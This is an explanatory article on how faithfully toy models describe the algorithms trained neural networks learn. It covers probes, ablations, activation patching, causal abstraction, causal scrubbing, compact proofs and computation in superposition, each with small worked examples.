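# How well toy models describe the algorithms that trained neural networks learn

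## What is a toy-model account of a neural network, and when is it faithful?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets. The finished network may translate French or add integers, but nobody wrote down the method it uses. Researchers who want to know the method often build a toy model, which is a network or task made small and artificial so that they can understand its workings fully. A toy-model account is the proposal that some other network works in the same way. It is faithful if the steps it describes match the steps that network carries out, which is a stricter requirement than giving the same answers.

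### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In many toy models that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 1 on the inputs (3, 5), because 6 − 5 = 1. On the inputs (1, 5) the sum is −3, so it outputs 0.

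A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. It computes $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the biases and $h$ the resulting activations. Deeper networks feed $h$ into another layer, and so on. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

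Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores the network's outputs, for instance by the average squared distance from the right answers, so that lower is better. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reduces any such system to four ingredients: an architecture (the arrangement of layers), a dataset, a task that the loss expresses, and a learning rule. According to the paper, a researcher can also record every weight and activation at every moment of training. But the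 system is so complex that the method the network has learned is still not obvious from these numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a word is plural. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generally treat a feature as a direction. A layer of 100 neurons produces 100 numbers, which fix a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the feature's strength is how far that point lies along the feature's direction. The usual example is word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that a direction represents gender. A feature's direction may or may not line up with a single neuron. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions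 by letting their directions overlap slightly.

### What researchers call a toy model

The term covers three rather different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is the construction, a network whose weights somebody writes by hand or by formula. The absolute value function gives a tiny example:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number if one has weight 1, the other has weight −1, and the output adds their activations. On the input −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the sum is 3. This example doesn't show what two neurons would learn in training.

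Researchers also use "toy model" for a small network trained by gradient descent on an artificial task. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) to return the absolute values of three numbers. Apart from a harmless rescaling of the weights, the network learned the construction, with one neuron handling the positive values of each input and another handling the negative values. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind chatbots, on the somewhat harder task of sorting lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50.

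Finally, a toy model may be an abstract algorithm, meaning a recipe without weights that someone thinks a network follows. For the sorting transformer, the recipe is to write the smallest number in the list that exceeds the number just written. In induction, a well-known recipe for language models, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that came after it. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the implementation. These recipes belong to the second. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Marr's levels to networks, where the implementation is the matrix multiplications. Researchers know the implementation completely and often know the goal well enough, but the algorithm is in dispute.

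### Two gaps to cross

An argument from a construction to a claim about a large language model requires two inferences, and evidence for or against one has little bearing on the other.

A construction can differ from a small network trained on the same task because the construction shows only that good weights exist. Gradient descent starts from random weights and may reach very different ones. Allen-Zhu (2025) writes in *Physics of Language Models* that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything", and supports this by comparing two language-model architectures that differ in their internal memory. One only accumulated information, while the other also had a rule for correcting what the memory already held. The second did better at every size, up to 8 billion parameters (weights and biases). Allen-Zhu then gave both an extra low-compute layer that mixes each position in the text with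 the three before it, and their average scores on 13 benchmarks came within 0.3 points of each other. Although the correcting rule could in principle use memory in more sophisticated ways, its benefit in practice may have come mostly from mixing neighbouring words.

The trained network with six neurons for three absolute values learned the construction, but that is about as easy a case as one could design. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where training did not find a known solution. The solution came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time, while software mutated the small networks that drew them. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs. One lineage produced a network that draws a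 skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network in ordinary layers without changing its computation, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the result by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

The two pictures look identical. The bred network has left-right symmetry from its early layers onward, and changing one particular weight alters the height of the mouth and little else. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. Two other Picbreeder images showed the same contrast. The bred network is not strictly a construction, since selection and mutation produced its weights, but like a construction it shows that a tidy solution existed in that architecture and that gradient descent reached a different one. The paper also suggests that large models are disordered in the same way, but a few small pictures cannot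 establish that hypothesis.

Findings from a small trained network may not hold for a large model trained on ordinary data. A language model has dozens of layers and learns thousands of tasks at once from text that nobody designed. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of their toy results would carry over. Simon and colleagues say that each of the nonlinear toy models theorists can solve exactly captures only part of how networks learn.

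Some findings from toy models do carry over to larger networks. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on real text and found that predictions from invented tasks, on networks of under 100 million parameters, largely held. But those predictions were about which architecture performs better, and two architectures can rank the same way at both scales whatever algorithms they learn. The sorting transformer offers more direct evidence about algorithms. It uses attention heads, which move information from one position in a sequence to another. In some training runs, Urdshals and Urdshals found a head that suppresses the numbers another head is copying. Earlier researchers had found heads of this kind in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, where there was evidence that such a head curbs overconfidence. In the sorter, however, it made the network slightly more confident.

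Whether two networks have the same mechanism depends on what counts as the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of different models can correspond: in function, in when they emerge during training, in their position in the network, in how they connect to other parts, and in the geometry of their weights. Trott then studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment in four sizes of the language model Pythia, using nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. The heads emerged very consistently at around a thousand training steps, but their position varied a good deal more. A claim that a large model contains a toy model's mechanism may therefore be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, so researchers need to say which sense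 they mean.

### Equal outputs do not fix the algorithm

An account can give the right output on every input and still be wrong about the method. Insertion sort and selection sort, for example, produce the same sorted list by different steps. Insertion sort builds up a sorted stretch at the left of the list by taking the next number and sliding it back to its place among those already there. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the unsorted part and swaps it with the first number in that part. Here are both on the list 3, 4, 2, 1.

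| | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 |
| After step 1 | 3 4 2 1 | 1 4 2 3 |
| After step 2 | 2 3 4 1 | 1 2 4 3 |
| After step 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

The two methods start and end in the same state for every list, so an observer could not tell which one a machine was running from any number of inputs and outputs. The intermediate states would distinguish them, because after step 2 the first entry of this list is 2 under insertion sort and 1 under selection sort.

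Changing the list partway through also distinguishes the two algorithms. If someone overwrites the last entry with a 0 after step 2, insertion sort moves the 0 to the front and returns 0, 2, 3, 4. Selection sort never goes back to places it has already filled, so it swaps the 0 with the 4 and returns 1, 2, 0, 4, which is not sorted. An intervention is a change of this kind to a network's internal activations or weights, made to see what happens to the output.

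Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the same comparison and adds that two sorting programs are probably the same program if their memory has to match after every step. This intuition motivates asking an account to match a network's intermediate steps.

### How closely an account can match

In the loosest kind of match, the account only has to give the network's outputs correctly on the training data or similar data. For example, we can add a third neuron to the two-neuron absolute-value network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, and subtract twice its activation from the output. If all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the third neuron always outputs zero, so "this network computes the absolute value" fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent on the loss will not remove the extra neuron, because it never activates and its gradient is therefore zero.

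Outputs on unusual inputs are a harder test. At $x = 3$ the account predicts 3, but the network returns 3 − 4 = −1. Faithfulness matters in practice mainly because people want to use an account to predict what a network will do in situations nobody has tried, where two mechanisms that agreed on every tested input can give different outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that several distinct explanations can fit the same observed behaviour equally well and then diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

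An even stricter standard requires the account to match the network's intermediate quantities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the account and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the values the account predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations there. Checking this match requires a translation between the algorithm's quantities, such as "the smallest number left", and the network's lists of activations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that an explanation needs a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that carry it out).

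If researchers are free to choose where in the network to look for an algorithm's intermediate quantities, the test can lose much of its rigour. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried two rival algorithms with different intermediate steps, and each fitted the network perfectly in more than one place. A match on intermediate quantities is much better evidence than a match on outputs, but it does not always single out one account.

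Requiring a toy model's weights to match those of the trained network is too strict. Doubling the weight into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, since $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(2x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$, and so does reordering the neurons in a layer. Olah notes that a network's weights are not canonical, because many different settings amount to the same mechanism. A mismatch in raw weights is therefore weak evidence against an account until someone has allowed for such changes.

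An account can also be right at one level of detail but omit something that matters at a finer one. Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same two-head sorting network on different collections of lists. Where neighbouring numbers in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, the heads divided the numbers from 0 to 50 into separate ranges, and each head copied the numbers in its own. Where the average gap was 2.2, one head copied the entire range and the other counteracted it. "Write the smallest number above the current one" describes both networks. But when each network was tested on the other's lists, the one trained on small gaps had a considerably higher loss, a difference that this description doesn't predict.

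## How can one test whether a network uses a proposed algorithm?

Two different algorithms can produce the same output for every input, so evidence that a network uses a particular one has to come from inside the network. Researchers can collect this evidence in several ways, some of which are much stronger tests than others.

A tiny example helps to compare them. Suppose somebody proposes that a network computes "(a AND b) OR c", where each input is 0 or 1, in two steps: it works out a AND b, then combines the result with c. The network has two neurons,

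$$k_1 = \text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 1), \qquad k_2 = \text{ReLU}(c),$$

and it answers 1 if $k_1 + k_2$ is above zero.

| Input (a, b, c) | a AND b | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The network gets all eight answers right. $k_1$ equals a AND b whenever c is 0, but this alone does not show that the network stores a AND b in $k_1$.

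### Reading a quantity out of the activations

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. It is often a weighted sum with a threshold. Here a probe would predict perfectly whether a and b are both 1, because $k_1 - k_2$ is 1 when they are and 0 or −1 otherwise.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. If we added a third neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ and gave it an output weight of zero, a probe could read "a but not b" from it perfectly, even though the neuron would not affect any answer. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the probe may have learned the property itself by picking up on spurious correlations.

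A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. A network with a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(a + b + 2c - 1)$, also computes (a AND b) OR c correctly on all eight inputs if it answers 1 whenever the neuron is active. The neuron's activation is 1 on both (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), but a AND b is true only on the first. No probe could recover a AND b from that activation, so this network does not follow the two-step algorithm of computing a AND b and then combining the result with c.

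### Removing a part

In an ablation, researchers replace part of a network's activations with uninformative values, such as zero or the average over many inputs, and measure how performance changes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By their account, the attention head puts far more weight on larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, regardless of its position in the list. The part of the attention calculation that depends on position should therefore be unnecessary. When they set it to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

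That was a good test because the account clearly implied that a particular part should not matter. We learn less from removing a part that should matter. Setting $k_1$ to zero in the tiny network changes only one of the eight answers, the one for (1,1,0), as we would expect if $k_1$ held a AND b. But $k_1$ is also 1 on (1,0,1), where a AND b is 0, and we can't see this from the ablation.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

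In activation patching, researchers record an activation while the network runs on a source input, then write it into the network's run on a base input. If the answer changes, the activation carries something that differs between the two inputs and affects the answer. In an interchange intervention, researchers also make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm and check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

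We can try this with $k_1$ as the counterpart of a AND b, and (0,0,0) as the base. With (1,1,0) as the source, a AND b becomes 1 in the algorithm, which outputs 1 OR 0 = 1. In the network, $k_1$ becomes 1 and the output is also 1, so the account passes. With (1,0,1) as the source, a AND b is 0, so the algorithm still outputs 0. But $k_1$ was 1 in the source run, so the network outputs 1 and the account fails.

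Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this idea into a general condition. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's values. It ignores any neurons left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

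Here $N_i$ stands for the network's activations after the intervention, $\tau$ for the translation, $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ for the values of the algorithm's variables after that intervention. Intervening on a variable in the algorithm must give the same result as intervening on its counterpart in the network. The full condition also covers the intermediate variables, but a common score, interchange intervention accuracy, measures only the share of swaps after which the final outputs agree.

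The failed swap counts against the proposed location but doesn't refute the algorithm, because $k_1 - k_2$ corresponds to a AND b even though $k_1$ alone does not. If we set this difference to its value in the source run and leave $k_2$ unchanged, the network agrees with the algorithm for all 64 pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention, in which one rewrites the activations in new coordinates, makes the swap there and converts back. In four of the 64 swaps, $k_1$ ends up at −1, which a ReLU neuron cannot output, so part of the test concerns states that the network never reaches by itself.

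One example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A handwritten network compares each pair and then compares the results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and the abstraction held for all 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. In a network trained on the same task, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but it fit after a learned rotation of the activations.

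The exhaustive check makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the search selected the rotation to make the account succeed. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind such causal claims.

### What a score has to beat

With $k_1$ as the counterpart of a AND b, the network and the algorithm agree after 56 of the 64 swaps, or 87.5%. Even a neuron with no connection to the output scores 52 out of 64, or 81%, because many swaps should not change the answer. If c is 1 in the base run, for instance, the answer is 1 whatever the value of a AND b. On a scale where the disconnected neuron scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, $k_1$ scores only a third.

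*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a scale of this sort for changes to a language model:

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{ablate}} - L_M}{L_0 - L_M}$$

$L_M$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{ablate}}$ is the loss after the change under test, and $L_0$ is the loss after deleting the whole layer's contribution. A score of 1 means the change did no harm, and 0 means it was as bad as deleting the layer. But deleting a layer can raise the loss so much that even a poor account of the algorithm scores well.

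The right baseline depends on the claim. If someone claims that a network with 40 neurons computes 60 functions, the baseline should be the naive solution, which gives each neuron one function and ignores the other 20. This solution gets 40 of the 60 exactly right, so a trained network's score is evidence of a cleverer algorithm only if it is better than that. For a probe, a natural baseline is the same network with random weights. Random layers still pass on much information about the input, so a probe that does equally well on them has found nothing that the network learned in training.

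### Resampling everything that should not matter

Causal scrubbing tests all of an account's claims about what doesn't matter at once. Researchers replace each activation with its value on an input chosen at random from those the account treats as equivalent at that point. Suppose the account is that $k_1$ matters only through a AND b. Then in the run on (0,0,0), we may take $k_1$ from any of the six inputs where a AND b is 0. On two of these, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), $k_1$ is 1, which flips the answer. Over all inputs, the scrubbed network is right 87.5% of the time, down from 100%.

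This test is demanding because leaving a pathway out of the account is likely to reduce accuracy. But it can miss errors about how a network stores a quantity. Suppose a network stores $1/x$, but according to the account it stores $x$. Two inputs with the same $x$ also have the same $1/x$, so none of the permitted replacements changes anything. Palumbo and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy has the same limitation. To distinguish the two accounts, one can compare the activations directly with the predicted values, allowing only a linear transformation between them.

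### A challenge with a hidden rule

In 2023 a researcher published a trained one-layer transformer as a challenge. Solvers had to find both the rule that generated its training labels and the method the network used. The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1, so a black-and-white picture of 113 by 113 squares can show its output for every possible input. The network's output was correct for 98.6% of inputs.

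The two researchers who solved it argued that the network had not learned the rule. In their account, each input number adds some amount along each of two directions in the network's 128-dimensional activations, and the network answers 1 if both totals pass a threshold. They found no formula for the amounts, which seemed to be a compressed memory of the picture, with gaps filled in from nearby squares. Attention seemed to contribute little, since the network gave the same answer 92.9% of the time when they fixed the weights that the heads put on each position at their averages. When they scrubbed everything their account called irrelevant, including the other 126 directions, accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%.

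Another researcher later argued that the same network did contain a coherent algorithm. In this account, the first number picks out a row of the picture, and groups of neurons push the whole row, or a stretch at its left or right end, towards 0 or 1. Four of the 1,024 neurons in the layer after attention, added together, reproduced the network's answer on 98.7% of squares. Attention also mattered somewhat more than the first pair had thought. Leaving one of the eight heads free and fixing the others raised agreement with the full network to 97.1%.

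This researcher observed that if the new account was right and the old one wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to detect the error. The two accounts may conflict less than this suggests, since one mostly describes the activations before the neurons and the other describes the neurons. In both accounts, the network only approximates the boundaries in the picture, so a solver who knew the true rule would have been wrong to assume that the network computed it exactly.

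The later researcher also set the weights of a similar transformer by hand, following the row-by-row account, and this transformer reproduced the hidden rule perfectly. The researcher acknowledged that this result is not evidence that the trained network uses the same method.

### Putting a hand-written part into the network

A hand-written part makes a better test if it takes the place of the trained part that it is supposed to describe. Palumbo and colleagues include this among four criteria for judging an account. They write the account as a program with one step for each part of the network, plus a translation from activations to the program's symbols and another one back. The criteria apply to every step:

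| | This step alone | All steps up to this one |
|---|---|---|
| The program's value matches the translated activation | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The final output stays the same when the program takes over | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each criterion has an error rate, the share of test inputs on which it fails. The criteria in the right-hand column detect errors that build up from one step to the next. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues corrupted 1% of the values output by the first step of one of their accounts. The component scores for the later steps did not change, but the error rate of the whole program rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

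They applied the criteria to two small transformers. One determines whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for its five variables makes all ten of its clauses true. It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. In their account, the network's first block gathers the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block check the formula against particular choices for the variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active enough. Trying every choice is feasible because five variables allow only 32.

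The account of the first block predicted the right clauses on every test formula, but substituting it for the real block still changed about 4% of final answers. The 34 neurons were described in two ways. The simpler description lists the choices of values that activate each neuron, and the fuller one also allows for choices that suppress it. The simpler description got at least one neuron wrong on 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the fuller one. Yet substituting the simpler description into the network changed only 0.3% of final answers, while substituting the fuller one changed 1.3%. Judging by final answers alone would therefore have favored the description that predicted the neurons less accurately.

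Palumbo and colleagues also had to raise the neuron values they substituted. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they substituted the program. Without this increase, substituting the two descriptions changed 13.5% and 25% of answers.

The other transformer adds numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023 that it does this with sines and cosines. When Palumbo and colleagues counted two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, this account matched the network perfectly. When they instead rounded the values of the middle step to one decimal place, the account did not match the network on any input. The account may still be good, but saying that it satisfies the criteria means little unless one knows what counted as a match. Palumbo and colleagues regard the criteria as necessary but possibly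 not sufficient.

### Proving a bound from the account

A compact proof covers all possible inputs, whereas the tests above usually run on a sample. Gross and colleagues use a proposed explanation of a network to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy from its weights. They can shorten the calculation for the parts of the network that the explanation covers. For the rest, they assume whatever would hurt accuracy most, so the proof works like an ablation with the worst possible replacement.

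For the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, a proof of accuracy that uses no explanation of how they work runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists. A shorter proof uses the network's structure, which guarantees that if the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied lists made from the same numbers. Still shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention favours larger numbers.

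| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full account | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one shortcut based on the account | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

A high guarantee isn't evidence of understanding by itself, because running the network on every list gives the highest guarantee and requires no understanding. The relevant measure is how much accuracy a proof of a given length can guarantee. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, and the one that uses more of the account guarantees twice as much accuracy. Gross and colleagues also compared networks under the same type of proof. Some of their proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight, and the guarantee tended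 to be higher for networks whose scores fit that pattern more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any causal account of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. But a low grade is hard to interpret, because the grade can fall without the account becoming less accurate. For example, attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the errors were small. In the proof, however, they had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof's guarantee useless.

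This problem grows with every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a more detailed account of networks trained on group operations gave tighter guarantees for proofs of the same length. It also outlines how to generate such proofs automatically for language models. So far the guarantees are informative only within a single layer of neurons and vacuous for a whole model.

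## How is a network supposed to compute more functions than it has neurons?

One family of toy models describes layers that compute more functions than they have neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. This can work only if any one input requires few of the functions. The theory grew out of a simpler model in which a network only stores features and reads them back.

### Storing more features than dimensions

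Elhage and colleagues built the standard model of storage in 2022. Each input $x$ lists the strengths of some invented features, which are usually zero and otherwise lie between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, $h = Wx$, and then tries to restore the original:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and the network uses the same direction to write the feature and to read it.

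The smallest interesting case has two features in one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. The input (0.8, 0) gives $h = 0.8$. The two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so the output is correct. The unwanted −0.8 is interference, the signal that one active feature produces in the readout of another. The scheme fails when both features are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives $h = 0.3$ and the output (0.3, 0). But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only about one in 200 of the inputs where at least one is.

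The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that any linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser (active less often).

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with 20 features of declining importance and five dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the five most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features grew sparser, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and later in other arrangements. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Opposite directions are useful because the ReLU sets negative interference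 to zero, so it adds no error, at least while only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias removes small positive interference too.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but they had doubts, mainly about whether this geometry and the way it develops in training would occur there too. They thought it seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

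This network only reconstructs its input, so we learn little about computation from it. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 neurons to return the absolute values of 100 numbers. Each absolute value takes two neurons, so without sharing neurons the network could compute only 20. With sparse inputs it handled more, partly by sharing neurons unequally. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 and −½ for two numbers, and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first number is 1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the first output and a spurious 4 to the second. If the second number is −1, it adds the correct 1 to the second output and a spurious ¼ to the first. When the first number would cause an error in the second output, another neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

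### Computing every AND at once

In that experiment, each input number arrived separately and the network had a single layer of hidden neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wanted a theory that also covers compressed inputs and many layers. They started with a task called Universal-AND, in which a single layer must compute the AND of every pair of $m$ input features. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and only a few are on at once. The naive solution gives each pair its own neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which takes about 50 million neurons for 10,000 features.

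In their construction, each input connects to each neuron with a small probability $p$, always with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of two particular inputs, one averages the activations of all the neurons that both inputs connect to.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each input connects to each neuron with probability 1/10. Any two inputs then have about 100 neurons in common. If three inputs are on, the readings are as follows.

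| Inputs of the pair that are on | What a shared neuron outputs | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, or 2 if the third active input also connects to it | 1.1 |
| One | 0, plus 1 for each other active input that connects to it | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0, unless at least two of the active inputs connect to it | 0.03 |

A cutoff of 0.6 separates the pairs that are on from the rest. The error stays small because a third input connects to only a tenth of the neurons that the pair shares, so it has little effect on their average. With an average over 100 neurons, readings in the middle row typically differ from 0.2 by only about 0.04.

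For the general proof, Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. A pair of inputs then shares about $p^2 d = \log^4 m$ neurons. A third input reaches a fraction $p$ of these, so the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. An error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ neurons, which for very large $m$ is far fewer than the naive $m^2/2$.

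The result is about very large $m$, and the proof uses loose bounds. With 1,000 inputs, $\log^8 m$ is already about 5 million, ten times what the naive solution needs. The example above does much better than the formula, but the theorem guarantees nothing at the size of the small trained networks it might be compared with.

The inputs may also be in superposition, as they would be in the middle of a real network. The layer then has to read each feature approximately before combining it with others, and interference in these readings means that it needs more neurons. The theorem gives about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$.

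Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights, positive and negative, allows the same readout. For each pair of inputs, the readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons where the signs differ. When both inputs are on, two weights of the same sign move a neuron's sum further than two that partly cancel, which leaves a positive difference after the ReLU. If either input is off, the two groups cancel on average.

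They take this as a reason to think real networks may use such a scheme, since training would start from weights that already support it. They also point out that, for the same reason, finding an AND in a trained layer with a probe is weak evidence that the network uses that AND.

### Why a second layer needs error correction

The readings in the table are 1.1, 0.2 and 0.03, where exact answers would be 1, 0 and 0. These errors are harmless if somebody applies a cutoff at the end, but they become a problem when another layer takes the readings as inputs.

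Suppose a layer of width $d$ carries $m$ features, and each reading is wrong by about $\varepsilon$. The next layer combines these readings into new ones. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each of the $m$ errors enters a given new reading with a weight of about that size and a random sign. Errors with random signs partly cancel, and $m$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{m}$ times one of them. The new error is roughly

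$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \approx \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

In superposition $m$ is larger than $d$, so the error grows at every layer. With 100 times as many features as neurons, the error grows tenfold per layer, so an error of 0.01 becomes as large as the signal after two layers. Having few active features doesn't prevent this, because the readings of inactive features are slightly wrong too.

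The remedy is a function that is flat near the correct values, such as

$$\text{round}(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)$$

This returns 0 for anything below ⅓ and 1 for anything above ⅔, so it would turn 0.2 into 0 and 1.1 into 1. But a network with more features than neurons has too few neurons to round each feature separately. Hänni and colleagues instead write each feature onto a random set of about $\sqrt{d}$ neurons, with weights of 1 or −1, and round the total at each neuron. If few features are active, these totals should be small whole numbers plus some error, which rounding removes.

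This works until $m$ reaches about $d^{1.5}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron receives contributions from about $m/\sqrt{d}$ features. If each contribution carries an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the total error is about $\sqrt{m/d^{1.5}}$, which has to stay below ⅓ for the rounding to succeed. By alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors, a network of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer, for almost all sufficiently sparse inputs.

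### Storing is far cheaper than computing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for the limit that no construction can beat. In their main task, a network must compute $F$ given two-input ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

Counting the possible tasks gives a lower bound on the number of neurons. Each list of ANDs is a different task, and one architecture can perform all of them only if its weights differ from task to task. The orderings of $F$ outputs alone give $F!$ tasks, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 F!$ bits, which is of the order of $F \log F$. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits, so a square weight matrix with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons on each side. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of neurons must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{F \log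 F}$, so $d$ neurons can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ functions. Adler and Shavit showed that the bound still holds if the network is always wrong on some fraction of inputs below a half. The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

A network can store far more features than it can compute. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so about $\log F$ dimensions are enough to record which few of $F$ features are active. These directions can be assigned at random, without specifying how the features depend on one another. To compute the features, the network needs weights that specify which inputs feed which output, and these weights take up space for every function, whether or not it is active.

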